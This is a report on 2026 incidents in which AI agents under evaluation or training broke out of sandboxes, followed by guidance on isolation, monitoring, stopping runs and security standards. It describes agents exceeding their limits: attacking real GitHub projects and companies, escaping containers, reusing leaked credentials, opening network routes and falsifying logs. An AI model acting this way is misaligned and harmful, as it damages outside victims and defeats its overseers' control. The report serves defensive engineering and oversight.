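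The edits did not make Mythos 5 attack less often. The model often agreed that attacking would cause harm, and then attacked. In other cases it justified the attack by wrongly concluding that the target was simulated. It never mistook a simulated target for a real one. If it had simply been confused, it would more likely have made both mistakes. UK AISI calls the pattern motivated reasoning, and found it more often in Mythos 5 than in less capable Anthropic models.

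Anthropic published its own analysis the same day. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Mythos 5 began the GitHub attack in 83% of replays from one point in the transcript, compared with 0–13% for three other models. The comparison is useful because every model started from the same situation, but it doesn't measure how likely a fresh run of Mythos 5 is to attack someone. In the original exercise, only 9 of its 43 runs contained any unsanctioned action.

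UK AISI's result is more worrying than Anthropic's finding on the PyPI case, where unambiguous evidence made Mythos 5 stop. Both findings may be right, because the two teams studied different attacks and presented the evidence differently. Either way, a tester cannot protect outsiders just by telling this model that they are real.

### A failure in training

OpenAI's incident of 20 September happened during a training run rather than an evaluation. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reported that an agent got past a filter on DNS, the system that turns web addresses into network addresses. The agent then sent queries to an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped the run. Unlike Irregular's environments, this one had a working restriction on internet access, but it was too weak.

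Training deserves separate attention because rules for cyber capability evaluations would not cover it, or OpenAI's earlier training incidents in May.

Anthropic's evidence about its own training is more reassuring, though it comes only from the developer. The company searched 481 million transcripts, including transcripts from training environments, and found no other case as severe as the four it had disclosed. It found biased reasoning in training transcripts, but the rate did not rise during training. Anthropic concludes that its training environments probably do not directly reward such reasoning, but it has not found a definite root cause.

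### What the counts leave out

None of these totals is a rate. Anthropic's first six runs out of 141,006 come to about one in 23,500, but that would measure the models' behaviour only if every run had offered the same chance of reaching the internet. UK AISI's 17 actions against 2 is also "a count, not a rate", as The Hacker News puts it, since the institute has not established that it tested both models under matching conditions. Its runs also influenced each other, because agents used accounts and instructions that earlier agents had left on GitHub. One of GPT-5.6 Sol's two actions depended on such a leftover.

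The number of known cases also depends on who looked for them. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach in July had not noticed the break-ins. Irregular learned of the problem from Anthropic, then told OpenAI, Meta and Google. If Anthropic had not reviewed its old transcripts, all of these cases might still be unknown. UK AISI also scanned around 40,000 of its earlier transcripts, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. A developer with no reported incidents may have run safer tests, or it may not have checked for incidents.

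The list was still growing in the autumn. The Indian Express also names China's Moonshot AI among the developers that have disclosed rogue or undesired behaviour by their agents.

The last column of the table below gives a judgement of which single control would most likely have protected outsiders in each case. For UK AISI, a simple allowlist of download sites might not have been enough, because GitHub, an obvious site to allow for getting tools, is also where the most serious attack took place.

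| Case | Type of failure | Who noticed | Control that would have stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, three incidents disclosed in July | Test believed to be offline | Anthropic, in a review of old transcripts | Blocking all outgoing traffic, and testing the block before the run |
| Anthropic, fourth incident (January 2026) | Test believed to be offline | Anthropic, while preparing transcripts for METR | The same tested block |
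| OpenAI, Meta and Google, in Irregular's tests | Test believed to be offline | Irregular, after Anthropic had alerted it | The same tested block |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Internet access granted on purpose | UK AISI's general security monitoring; separately, a member of the public | An offline range with the necessary tools supplied in advance |
| OpenAI, 20 September 2026 | Weak restriction in training | OpenAI | Blocking all outgoing traffic by default, instead of relying on a DNS filter |

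## How can a test be isolated, watched and stopped?

In UK AISI's July exercise, virtual machines kept the agents away from the institute's own systems, but an open connection let them reach outside systems. Testers decide on each part of the isolation separately, so one part could be strict and another absent. The institute's sandboxing guidelines distinguish three parts: tools, host and network. The choice of tools determines which actions an agent can request. Host isolation limits what the agent's code can do to the machine it runs on, and network isolation limits which other machines it can contact.

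According to UK AISI, the guidelines recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of each evaluation. A security quiz needs no tools, so its host and network settings hardly matter, but a cyber range needs a command line and attack software, so those settings have to be strict to compensate. In July, UK AISI did the opposite by leaving the network open for its cyber tests, where agents were most likely to harm outsiders, while using fine-grained network controls in all its other evaluations.

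Restricting an agent's tools is the weakest protection. In the joint international exercise, agents turned to Python when testers took away their command line. It is safer to assume that an agent can run any command and rely on the host and network to contain it.

### The ladder of isolation

#### A container

A container stops an agent from reading another run's files or damaging the host by accident, and one machine can start many containers within seconds. But containers share the core of the host's operating system, and a flaw there can give an agent control of the whole machine. OpenAI reports that on 19 July its agents used a recently published Linux flaw to get out of a container and take over its host. Installing updates promptly would probably have closed that route, but updates cannot protect against a zero-day. A container also does little to restrict network traffic unless someone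 configures it to.

#### A virtual machine

Inside a virtual machine, the same kind of flaw gives an agent control of only the simulated computer. To get further, the agent needs another flaw, in the software that runs the virtual machines. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly, which adds up over tens of thousands of runs. Lightweight versions called micro virtual machines reduce this overhead, and OpenAI made them a requirement for its research containers on 20 July.

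Models can escape hardened virtual machines. OpenAI later set its own models to attack its new defences, and its *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists such escapes among the findings. Even a perfect virtual machine does not protect outsiders if it has an internet connection.

#### Filtered egress

A strict allowlist prevents an agent that mistakes a real company for its fictional target from reaching that company. It would have protected the businesses attacked in Irregular's tests.

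The permitted destinations remain a risk. GitLab, which hosts software projects and runs coding agents, points out that an agent that takes over a permitted service also gains that service's connections. A permitted site can also be the target, as GitHub was in UK AISI's exercise.

Most of the cost is staff time, because somebody has to decide whether to allow each destination, and leaving out a necessary one can break a task. The filter also needs testing, since the agent in OpenAI's incident of 20 September got out through a fault in the DNS configuration.

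#### No live internet

At this level, the environment has no route to the internet, either directly or through another service, and the tester supplies copies of whatever the task needs. An agent can no longer reach outsiders by mistake or by misusing a permitted site, and would have to break through the boundary to reach them. It can still attack the tester's own network, other test runs and any service the runs share.

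A sandbox can also contain clues about who is running the test. In April 2026 UK AISI reported that it had placed OpenClaw, an open-source agent, in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite some countermeasures, the agent identified the institute by name, inferred who one of the human operators was and pieced together a timeline of some of the institute's research. Such details could help an agent that escapes, and an agent that realises who is testing it could behave differently.

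The copies take work to make and go out of date, and tests lose some realism. OpenAI's *Inside the Codex sandbox* describes the same trade-off in an ordinary product, where switching off network access stops a coding agent from uploading private data but also from downloading software it needs.

#### A physically separate network

The strictest isolation is to run the test on separate hardware with no cable or wireless link to any other network, so a firewall mistake cannot open a path to the internet.

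People still carry files in and out of an air-gapped room, and those files can do harm later. *Inside the Codex sandbox* gives the example of an agent that tampers with an installed package, which the user's editor then runs outside the sandbox. Testers should therefore treat everything that leaves the room as hostile, including the results. An air-gapped room is also the most expensive form of isolation, because the tester needs dedicated computers, staff on site and a way to bring in the model.

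### Why a true air gap is hard

The most capable models run on large clusters of specialised chips, which connect to storage, scheduling software and the systems engineers use to keep everything running. A developer that wants an air gap has to set aside some of this equipment and duplicate the services around it. That is expensive but conceivable for a test that lasts a few days. An air gap for a training run that occupies a whole cluster means disconnecting the cluster and having engineers work on site.

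Outside evaluators usually reach the model over the internet. The developer keeps the weights on its own servers, and the evaluator's scaffold exchanges text with the model, so disconnecting the scaffold would end the test. Moving the weights to the evaluator's site would allow an air gap but would give thieves a second place to steal them from. The evaluator could instead bring its range to an isolated cluster at the developer, which would keep the weights in one place but make the evaluator depend on the developer's equipment and staff. For most tests, the practical choice is to keep the range offline except for one narrow link to the model, and to keep that link outside the agent's control.

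#### How a shared service undoes the gap

Agents also need software packages, and they got out through the internet connection of OpenAI's package manager, Artifactory. Cutting that connection would have protected outsiders, but runs could still have passed data to each other through the shared service. In July an agent replaced a trusted test image, a ready-made copy of a target system, in Artifactory's store with its own version so that its assigned target would load it and the agent could complete the task. OpenAI found no evidence that any run used the altered image. On 19 July agents built on a different model found key material that earlier agents had left in the store and used it to regain administrator access. To prevent this, each run needs its own copy of the package server, which the tester deletes afterwards.

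To check whether an environment is closed, a tester can list every service the agent can contact, then everything those services can contact, and continue until the list stops growing. If the list includes a public address, the environment is not air-gapped.

The list is reliable only if agents cannot change the network. On 19 July, after gaining administrator control of a research cluster, OpenAI's agents created public entry points in its cloud network that potentially exposed a limited part of its internal infrastructure to the internet. OpenAI now plans controls to stop workloads from changing their own network boundaries. Agents must not be able to get any credential that gives access to these controls.

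### What an offline test keeps of realism

Testers can copy some online resources, such as software packages and documentation, to a local server, where they work as well as the originals. Testers can also simulate part of the internet, with search pages, code-hosting sites and companies that exist only inside the range. An agent that looks up its target by name then finds the simulated company and cannot reach a real one by mistake.

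A simulation can also show how an agent behaves when it has a chance to harm outsiders, without exposing a real open-source project to attack. UK AISI measured Astra's unsanctioned supply-chain attacks this way.

Offline tests leave out anything the designers did not think to include. A human attacker can look up a technique published yesterday, download an obscure tool or deceive a real employee. Success offline is therefore more informative than failure. The two Astra models showed that they had the skill when they solved the Zero Energy range without internet access. A model that fails offline may lack the skill, or it may just lack a tool it could have found online.

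Diario TI's *Proponen evaluar agentes de IA* reports a proposal by Ava Callegari to open tests up in stages. Tests would begin with simulated networks and copied services, then move to monitored environments with authorised destinations and decoy data. Access to outside systems would be exceptional and would require an explicit list of destinations. This order is sensible because a model that succeeds at the first stage may never need the later ones. A model that fails offline is probably less dangerous to connect, although one that failed only because it lacked a tool may still be a skilled attacker.

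### A range redesigned to run offline

Suppose a cyber range imitates a company network of ten machines, and the agent works from an eleventh. The agent downloads packages through the evaluator's shared mirror, looks up documentation on the web and runs on a model hosted by the developer. The table shows one way to take this range offline. Several of the changes address failures that occurred in 2026.

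| Connection in the old design | Replacement | Check before the run |
|---|---|---|
| Package downloads through a shared mirror | A read-only server inside the range with a fixed set of packages, copied afresh for each run | Compare the files with the approved list, install each tool, and confirm that the server cannot contact any outside address |
| Web searches and documentation | A dated copy of selected pages, served inside the range | Request a page that is not in the copy, which should fail |
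| Public DNS | A name server that knows only the range's own names | Look up real domains, which should fail, and the target's name, which should lead to the simulated company |
| Link from the agent's machine to the model | A scaffold outside the range that contacts the model, sends commands in and brings results out | Try to contact the model's servers from the agent's machine, which should fail |
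| Shared login details | Credentials that work only in this run | Search the machines for leftover keys, and try the new credentials on other systems |
| A log server that agents can reach | A collector outside the range that agents cannot contact | Try to read, change and delete a log entry from the agent's machine |
| The cloud system that manages the network | Staff access only, through a separate account | Try to open a new network route from inside the range |

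A script should make these attempts from every machine in the range, because the agent may take over any of them. The tester should also open a forbidden connection to a server it owns and confirm that the alarm goes off and the run stops.

Someone then has to solve the range by the intended route, using only the packages supplied, to check that moving it offline hasn't made the task impossible. Impossible tasks have led OpenAI's agents to look for other routes. UK AISI is adding checks that its tasks are correctly specified and solvable.

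If any check fails, the run should not start. GitLab's documentation describes a weaker rule. If a condition its sandbox requires is not met, the agent's job runs without the sandbox and only logs a warning. GitLab now offers a setting that makes the job fail instead, though this cannot guarantee isolation for projects that use their own container images.

The tester should also record the configuration used for each run. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right* asks whether an evaluator that discovers a configuration error three months later could tell a client which of the client's runs were affected. Unless the evaluator can look this up in its records, it may have to search old transcripts for signs of trouble, as Anthropic did.

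The redesigned range is still not air-gapped, because the scaffold connects to the model over the internet. The scaffold should therefore treat everything from the range as untrusted text and do nothing except pass messages between the range and the model. Removing this last link would require running the model on the same isolated network.

Some agents will request packages that the range doesn't have. By logging these requests, the tester can roughly estimate how much the offline design limits the agents. If many runs stall after the agent requests the same tool, the tester can add it to the next version of the range.

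### Watching the run

Monitors can watch the network, the machines and the agent itself. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's newer system, in which simple detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it generates and pass possible problems to slower automated investigators that use more computing power. These examine the agent's actions and available reasoning for signs of unauthorised access, data theft or attempts to defeat safeguards. OpenAI requires this monitoring whenever it gives tools to a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol during training or evaluation. The company estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing needed to run the model, though this varies widely between workloads.

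Monitoring that relies on people to respond can be too slow. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect concerning activity. Responders then have 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm, so an hour can pass before anyone has to pause the run. That would have been soon enough to prevent most of the 34-hour attack in UK AISI's exercise. But on 11 July, OpenAI's agents shared Hugging Face's production credentials on the message board within 26 minutes of obtaining them. Stopping something that fast requires a control that blocks the action automatically.

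Automatic blocking is easier in an offline test because no legitimate action involves a public address. Tripwires similarly detect actions that no task requires. For example, a tester can plant a false password and stop the run if an agent uses it. OpenAI said in August that it was adding deception-based tripwires and automated probes that regularly check whether its controls work.

Monitors also need records that agents cannot alter. OpenAI says it has seen its agents try to falsify their logs, but that none of the attempts it observed affected the copies its monitors and graders see.

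### Stopping the run

Someone on duty needs the authority to stop a run without asking the team that wants the results. OpenAI now gives that authority to the responders it pages, after its on-call staff let the June run continue.

An alert may also go unanswered. In August OpenAI was still working on a way to end evaluations automatically if responders did not reply quickly. By November it had automated the stop in one case, when monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026).

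A more general solution is to require that permission for each run be renewed regularly. A control service might grant permission for ten minutes at a time and end the run when it expires, even if the monitor breaks down or nobody responds. The US agencies' voluntary practices also call for shutdown policies that cover monitor outages, according to The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices*.

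OpenAI announced a central stop system called Control Room on 9 November, according to its *Safety* news page. It can stop further model output from a research workload within 35 seconds of an instruction. OpenAI explains that the system is part of the infrastructure that runs the models, so research teams do not each have to build their own. A central system should also help staff find everything that needs stopping. By 23 July, OpenAI staff had reported that all workloads using the model family behind the Hugging Face attack were shut down, but they later found another checkpoint from that family and shut it down on 29 July.

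The 35 seconds are counted from when the instruction is given. On 19 July, more than five hours passed between the alert and the first attempts to stop the runs, so a faster switch would have made little difference unless the decision to stop them had also come sooner.

Stopping the model does not stop programs it has already started elsewhere. OpenAI's agents had installed software on Hugging Face's servers that could keep running without them. So responders also have to isolate the affected machines and cancel any credentials the agents hold. When UK AISI ended its July runs, it also isolated the relevant machines and disabled internal access to its most capable models.

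False alarms do little harm in most evaluations. Even a long run on Zero Energy cost little, so stopping one by mistake does far less damage than an uncontrolled agent could do to outsiders. Pausing a large training run costs far more, which is a reason to save its progress often so it can resume from a recent point.

### When to restart

On 6 July, three attempts to reach outside addresses through OpenAI's rebuilt Artifactory server failed, but agents got out through it less than 36 hours later. A check limited to the repaired routes would have passed. Before a test restarts, someone also has to look for new routes out, preferably someone who did not make the repairs.

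OpenAI has since restarted work more slowly. It decides on each workload separately, and on 18 August a significant number were still waiting to move to more secure environments. After the September bypass, it halted training and evaluation of its most capable models for 11 days.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that a specific activity is safe enough to go ahead, though OpenAI describes full safety cases as an aspiration.

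A useful safety case for a restart would identify the route the agents used, show what now blocks it, and give evidence that a serious search for other routes found none. OpenAI could have supplied the first two on 7 July but not the third.

### What changed after the incidents, and who has tested it

OpenAI's network rules became stricter overall, but its August plan was looser than the restrictions it imposed in July. On 20 July it denied all outgoing traffic from its research containers, and it later removed Artifactory from them. The August plan allowed high-risk workloads to use a cached copy of the web where a specific workflow needed it, and other research to fetch live pages if OpenAI approved the case. It also called for two independent layers of network isolation, so that one failure would not give a workload access to the internet.

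The September bypass suggests that the affected run did not yet have this protection, because a single fault gave the agent limited internet access. On 23 October OpenAI said it would no longer allow frontier models to access the internet during training (Campbell, 2026, *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*). OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, sets out the same approach, with sandboxes, virtual machines, and network and cloud boundaries as separate layers.

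The offline rule does not cover models that OpenAI's staff use internally. Staff can give these models access to more of the internet, the company's Slack workspace, its code and its internal infrastructure. OpenAI says it then relies more on the model's alignment, system-level safeguards and live monitoring. An agent that misbehaved in this setting could reach outsiders even if it had been trained entirely offline.

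Anthropic said on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its higher-risk training environments for several weeks. A pause prevents new incidents while it lasts but does not change the environments. Advance checks and live log review, which Anthropic accepts were missing from Irregular's tests, would be a more lasting fix. Irregular has since worked on documenting its setups and revalidating its test environments, according to SC Media.

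UK AISI is building fine-grained network controls into its cyber ranges and introducing monitoring that can block an action during a test. Internet access used to be the default for its cyber tests, but staff must now justify it for each evaluation. On 1 October the institute published an update on its security changes and the remaining work. Its policy still allows more live internet access than OpenAI's rule for training. Zero Energy produced useful results offline, so a tester who wants a live connection should have to show what the offline version would miss.

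No outside organisation appears to have published a test of these new controls. OpenAI has tested its own controls, using its strongest models as attackers. It reports that, besides escaping from virtual machines, the models found new paths to the internet and ways to communicate between supposedly isolated tasks. Publishing these findings makes the tests more credible, but OpenAI chose the attackers, the targets and what to disclose. CrowdStrike, a security company, helped validate key findings of OpenAI's investigation, which is different from testing the rebuilt defences.

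UK AISI has attacked the internal monitors of frontier AI companies to look for weaknesses, and published early lessons on 23 July, before OpenAI expanded its monitoring. The institute had also used frontier models to search its own research platform for misconfigurations. It described that exercise on 7 July, three weeks before it discovered its own incident. Exercises like these can show whether a system's security limits hold, but someone still has to check whether the limits were set correctly. The search was unlikely to prevent the institute's incident, because the open internet connection was a deliberate choice.

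The router error on the Zero Energy range is the closest thing to a field test of offline containment. It gave agents unintended access but no route to the internet. This evidence comes from a single range, and UK AISI both built the range and reported the result.

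## Which security standards cover a test environment?

The most detailed rules for test environments are ten voluntary practices that three US agencies published on 16 October 2026, after the break-ins at Hugging Face and elsewhere. Older standards cover parts of a test environment, since a sandbox needs credentials, network rules and alarms like any other computer system. But they are mostly designed to protect an organisation's own information or a model's weights, and in 2026 AI agents also attacked other people's systems.

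### General security standards

ISO/IEC 27001 is a voluntary standard from two international bodies, ISO and the IEC. Organisations often adopt it because customers demand it, and independent certifiers check whether they comply. The standard requires an organisation to assess the risks to its information, choose controls and keep both under review. The 2022 edition lists 93 controls to consider. Several suit a sandbox, including limits on access rights, separate networks, documented configurations and separation of test systems from live ones.

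The organisation decides which of its systems the certificate covers, so a developer can certify its public product and leave out its research clusters. Within that scope, the risk assessment covers risks to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of the organisation's information. UK AISI's virtual machines would have done well in this assessment because they kept agents away from the institute's own systems. The assessment would have included the danger to an open-source project on GitHub only if someone had thought to add it.

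SOC 2 is a type of audit report created by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The audit is voluntary, and the company chooses which systems the auditor examines. One of the security criteria deals specifically with threats from outside the system's boundaries. Another restricts who can move information out of the system, which might apply to an agent that uploads company data but has little relevance to one that guesses a stranger's password.

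In a Type 2 report, the auditor checks whether controls worked over a period of months instead of just reading a description of them. Such a check could have helped Irregular's clients, who relied on a description of the tests as offline. However, the auditor tests only the controls the company has listed, so the audit would have covered the blocking of outgoing traffic only if the company had listed it.

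NIST's Cybersecurity Framework (CSF) 2.0, published in 2024, is a voluntary list of security outcomes under six headings: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Organisations choose which systems to apply it to, and can include a sandbox. The US agencies cite CSF outcomes beside most of their new technical controls. For example, they link allowlists to an outcome about protecting networks from unauthorised access and use. An evaluator could have worked out from the CSF alone that an allowlist was needed, but could also have claimed to follow the CSF without using one.

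### Standards for protecting model weights

In *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, set out five security levels for protecting weights from theft. The levels bind nobody unless a developer, customer or government adopts them. Each is defined by the strongest attacker that a system should probably be able to withstand:

- **Level 1:** amateurs.
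- **Level 2:** professional hackers making opportunistic attempts.
- **Level 3:** cybercrime groups and insiders.
- **Level 4:** standard operations by the world's leading hacking organisations, such as those of major states.
- **Level 5:** the top-priority operations of the most capable of those organisations.

A test agent most resembles the insider at RAND's level 3, since it starts inside the system and may have working credentials. But that insider is trying to steal the weights, not to attack outsiders.

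Some controls on outgoing traffic are also meant mainly to prevent the theft of model weights. In May 2025 Anthropic described limits on how much data can flow out of the systems that hold its weights. Weights are very large files, so a slow connection gives staff time to notice a theft. Such a limit would hardly slow an agent that was logging in to someone else's database, because logging in requires sending very little data.

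#### The EU Code of Practice

The European Commission published the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025. The Code's safety and security chapter applies to the most capable models. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires providers of these models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure adequately. Following the Code is one way to show that they do.

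Signatories must set a security goal that names the attackers they intend to withstand, including insiders and outsiders who don't work for a state. The detailed measures mostly protect unreleased weights, for example through encryption and restricted access.

The Code also treats the model itself as a possible insider. Signatories have to guard against self-exfiltration, in which a model copies its own weights to the outside, and the Code lists sandboxes such as virtual machines as a suitable measure. Of the older rules, this comes closest to requiring that an agent be contained, but its purpose is to protect the weights. The Code applies to companies that provide models, so it puts no direct duties on an evaluator such as Irregular or a government body such as UK AISI.

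### The developers' own frameworks

Sixteen companies agreed to publish safety policies at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. According to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), twelve had published policies by December 2025. Developers write these policies themselves and can change them, although California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish a framework and follow it.

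All the policies METR studied for its original 2024 report used capability thresholds. When a model reaches a threshold, such as a given level of hacking skill, the developer has to strengthen its protections. This works poorly for cyber capability evaluations, because the developer learns that the model has crossed the threshold by running the test, and the test runs under protections based on an earlier estimate of the model's ability.

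The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework requires safeguards before release for a model with "High" capability, and also during development for a "Critical" model. It therefore covers the sandbox only for Critical models. OpenAI first designated a model Critical for cyber capability seven weeks after the Hugging Face intrusion. The framework also lists ways to argue that a misaligned model is safe enough, one of which is that the surrounding system prevents it from doing severe harm. That argument could apply to a sandbox, but the framework does not say how to build one.

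The third version of Google's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) matches capability thresholds to RAND's security levels, so its security recommendations, like RAND's, focus on protecting model weights. It also covers models that might interfere with their operators' control.

Earlier versions of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy included a security standard for protecting model weights against theft. Version 3.0, which took effect in February 2026, is built around published safety roadmaps and risk reports. A developer can use a risk report to describe how it contains its tests, but the report does not set a minimum that every test must meet.

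### The ten key practices of October 2026

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) deals with agents that act outside their limits during training or evaluation. CAISSI wrote it for NIST, together with the National Security Agency (NSA) and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). Its practices fall into five stages: prepare, detect, respond, recover and report.

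The practices apply to outside evaluators as well as developers. CISA says they are particularly for unreleased agents "with reduced safeguards", as The Vanguard USA reports, so they cover testing with safeguards off. Developers and evaluators also had some influence on the text, because members of a NIST consortium group on monitoring and containing agents gave feedback, according to ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*.

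#### Control incidents and near-misses

The agencies define a control incident as an event in which agents take "significant uninstructed actions" that compromise limits set by the operator. These limits may define the task's scope or ensure human oversight, and can be "explicit or implicit". In Irregular's tests, the prompt did not specify where Claude could look for the flag, but the operator clearly meant it to stay inside the simulation. The break-ins therefore count as control incidents even though Claude broke no written rule. The definition also does not require an outside victim, so it covers the attack by OpenAI's agents on the company's own research cluster.

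An action is uninstructed if neither the operator nor an adversarial source directed the agent to take it. This excludes actions caused by prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the agent reads. In TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, the chief operating officer of Mitiga, a security company, objects to this exclusion. A victim suffers the same damage either way, but the distinction helps testers tell an attack from a problem with the model or the test.

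The definition is less clear when agents influence each other. One of OpenAI's agents hesitated to run code on Hugging Face's systems until another agent told it to go ahead. If the other agent counts as an adversarial source, part of the attack falls outside the definition. It makes more sense to treat the agents as a group, since no human or outside attacker directed any of them.

A near-miss is an event that did not become a control incident but posed a reasonably foreseeable or imminent risk of one. The Irregular runs in which a model had an unintended internet connection but stayed inside the simulation seem to qualify. The definition doesn't specify whether thousands of runs with the same fault count as one near-miss or thousands, which would make a large difference to any published count. The agencies list severity scores for incidents as an area for future work.

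The agencies distinguish control incidents, in which the AI system is the source, from cybersecurity incidents, in which a system or its information is the target. One event can be both, as the Hugging Face intrusion was. An agent can also cause a control incident without hacking anything, for example by making an unauthorised payment or contacting someone outside the test.

#### Technical controls

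Several of the ten technical measures in the first practice would have dealt directly with the weaknesses of OpenAI's shared package server. NIST, NSA and CISA recommend giving agents only the access their task needs, discarding infrastructure after one use where possible, and limiting communication between agents to intended channels.

The agencies recommend limiting network access to a strict allowlist "where possible" and sending any necessary traffic through a monitored gateway. "Where possible" leaves room for a tester who believes a realistic test needs the open internet, as UK AISI once did. That tester would still have to send the traffic through the gateway, where monitoring might have exposed the GitHub attack before its third day.

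Operators should also give agents clear instructions about the task's scope and any restrictions. This takes little effort and is worth doing, but it probably would not have stopped Mythos 5. The agencies also tell operators to expect that agents "will frequently locate and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities". That assumption would have ruled out restarting tests on OpenAI's hastily repaired server.

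The agencies single out as dangerous the channels an agent could use to copy model weights or to run a model where nobody is monitoring it. OpenAI's September incident, in which an agent sent queries to an outside chatbot, arguably involved the second kind.

The remaining measures cover stopping agents and testing the controls. Operators should write a policy for defined scenarios, be able to enforce it automatically, and be able to block or end an agent's activity quickly. Humans and AI systems should both attack the controls before anyone relies on them, but AI systems should take part only if actions outside their scope could not harm critical systems.

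#### Organisation and monitoring

Operators should run drills, agree in advance how to score severity, and set up a channel for outsiders to report incidents. The channel helps only if outsiders can identify the operator. In UK AISI's exercise, a member of the public spotted the malicious code on GitHub but would have had no obvious way of knowing whose agent had written it.

Senior leaders should see a structured risk assessment before a training run or evaluation starts, and allow it only if they find the risk acceptable. One assessment can cover many runs, according to the National Law Review's law-firm summary of all ten practices. That makes the rule workable for a test with tens of thousands of agents, but an error in the assessment then affects all of them.

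During a run, operators should monitor the model, the software around it, the host machine and the network. They should block agents' access to the logs and place "canaries", decoys that reveal when an agent has crossed its boundary. They should also assume that an agent's output may contain an attack on the monitor reading it.

Mitiga's executive points out that these four layers do not include identity, meaning the accounts and access tokens through which an agent acts. His company sells security services, so it has an interest in finding gaps, but this one is relevant to the failures of 2026, when agents got into several companies with credentials they had found. A login with a valid password can look normal on the network. The practices do address credentials elsewhere, by limiting access and cancelling any credentials an agent has obtained.

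Johnson (2026), in *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*, interprets the guidance as a warning against relying solely on AI monitors. But METR's president, Chris Painter, told Congress in October that leading developers rely almost entirely on such monitors during tests because there is too much data for people to read.

#### Response and recovery

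The agencies want operators to keep the evidence needed to reconstruct an incident, including model weights, logs, the agent's reasoning and any actions the controls rejected. They also want operators to shut down the agents involved and pause similar ones. Humans should verify the key facts, and models from a different family should cross-check them. METR's investigation would have fallen short on the last point, since one of the models behind the Hugging Face attack also did the analysis.

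Before restarting, operators should rebuild from verified versions and check that the monitors, logs, allowlists and shutdown mechanisms all work. They should then confirm that the new controls would have caught the incident, for example by replaying what the agent did. A replay tests only the route the agent took, so operators also need to search for others, using the kind of search the agencies recommend before deployment.

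Incidents during training need extra care because the model may have learned from them. The agencies advise operators to avoid reinforcing the behaviour or making it harder to detect. For instance, if a developer simply trains a model to stop writing about its plans, the model may keep the plans but no longer reveal them in its visible reasoning.

#### Voluntary reports

Operators should notify everyone whose systems an agent compromised or exploited, including those who were not the final target. In the Hugging Face case, that would include the Modal customer whose application served as a base for the attack. Operators should also share timelines and transcripts with the victims' investigators.

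Once operators have met any legal duty to report, the agencies ask them to send information about control incidents and near-misses to CAISSI and the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center. These reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, and on any systems it compromised. An ordinary breach report might omit these details, which other testers could use to check their own environments. Near-misses would be especially useful because they reveal weak controls before anyone gets hurt, but a company has little incentive to report them voluntarily. The agencies also ask operators to tell the public as early as feasible, where appropriate.

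#### How much weight the practices carry

No certifier checks organisations against the practices, and terms such as "significant" actions and "where possible" leave much to the operator's judgement. A company's own leaders could also accept a poor risk assessment. The practices may still gain force indirectly. A lawyer writing in the National Law Review predicts that they will become a benchmark for whether a company acted reasonably, and that the new definitions will appear in contracts, insurance questionnaires and lawsuits. A client could already write the allowlist and the checks before a restart into its contract with an evaluator.

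### Do the older standards face the wrong way?

The table compares the standards with four of the 2026 failures involving AI agents. The entries for ISO 27001, SOC 2 and the CSF assume that the organisation has included its test environment in the scope of those standards.

| Standard | Shared credentials (OpenAI) | Unverified offline setting (Irregular's tests) | Open internet access (UK AISI) | Alert that stopped nothing (OpenAI, 27 June) |
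|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISO 27001 | Covers it through access controls | Requires risk-based controls, which can include configuration reviews | Leaves it to the organisation's risk assessment | Expects an incident procedure, but not an automatic stop |
| SOC 2 | Covers it through access criteria | Auditor checks the block only if the company lists it as a control | Concentrates on outside threats and on data leaving | Expects a response, but not an automatic stop |
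| NIST CSF 2.0 | Covers it | Expects managed configurations | Supports an allowlist without requiring one | Expects containment, but sets no time limit |
| RAND's levels | Cover access to weights | Little bearing if the test site holds no weights | Little bearing on attacks that leave the weights in place | Cover signs of weight theft |
| EU Code | Covers access to unreleased weights | Expects sandboxes against self-exfiltration | Same purpose, so attacks on strangers are a side issue | Mainly covers threats to the weights |
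| Developers' frameworks | Mainly cover access to weights | Depends on thresholds and on what the developer asks of its evaluator | Depends on thresholds; UK AISI has no such framework to follow as a developer | OpenAI's requires safeguards in development for Critical models |
| US key practices | Limited access and single-use infrastructure | Testing of controls before use | Strict allowlist where possible, and a monitored gateway | Automated enforcement and shutdown policies |

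The claim is right about RAND's levels and most of the EU Code. It also fits SP 800-61, NIST's main guide to incident response, first published in 2004 and last revised in 2025. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) explains that the guide is for cybersecurity incidents. But its definition of an incident includes violations of an organisation's own security policies, so an agent's breach of its operator's rules can qualify even without an outside attacker.

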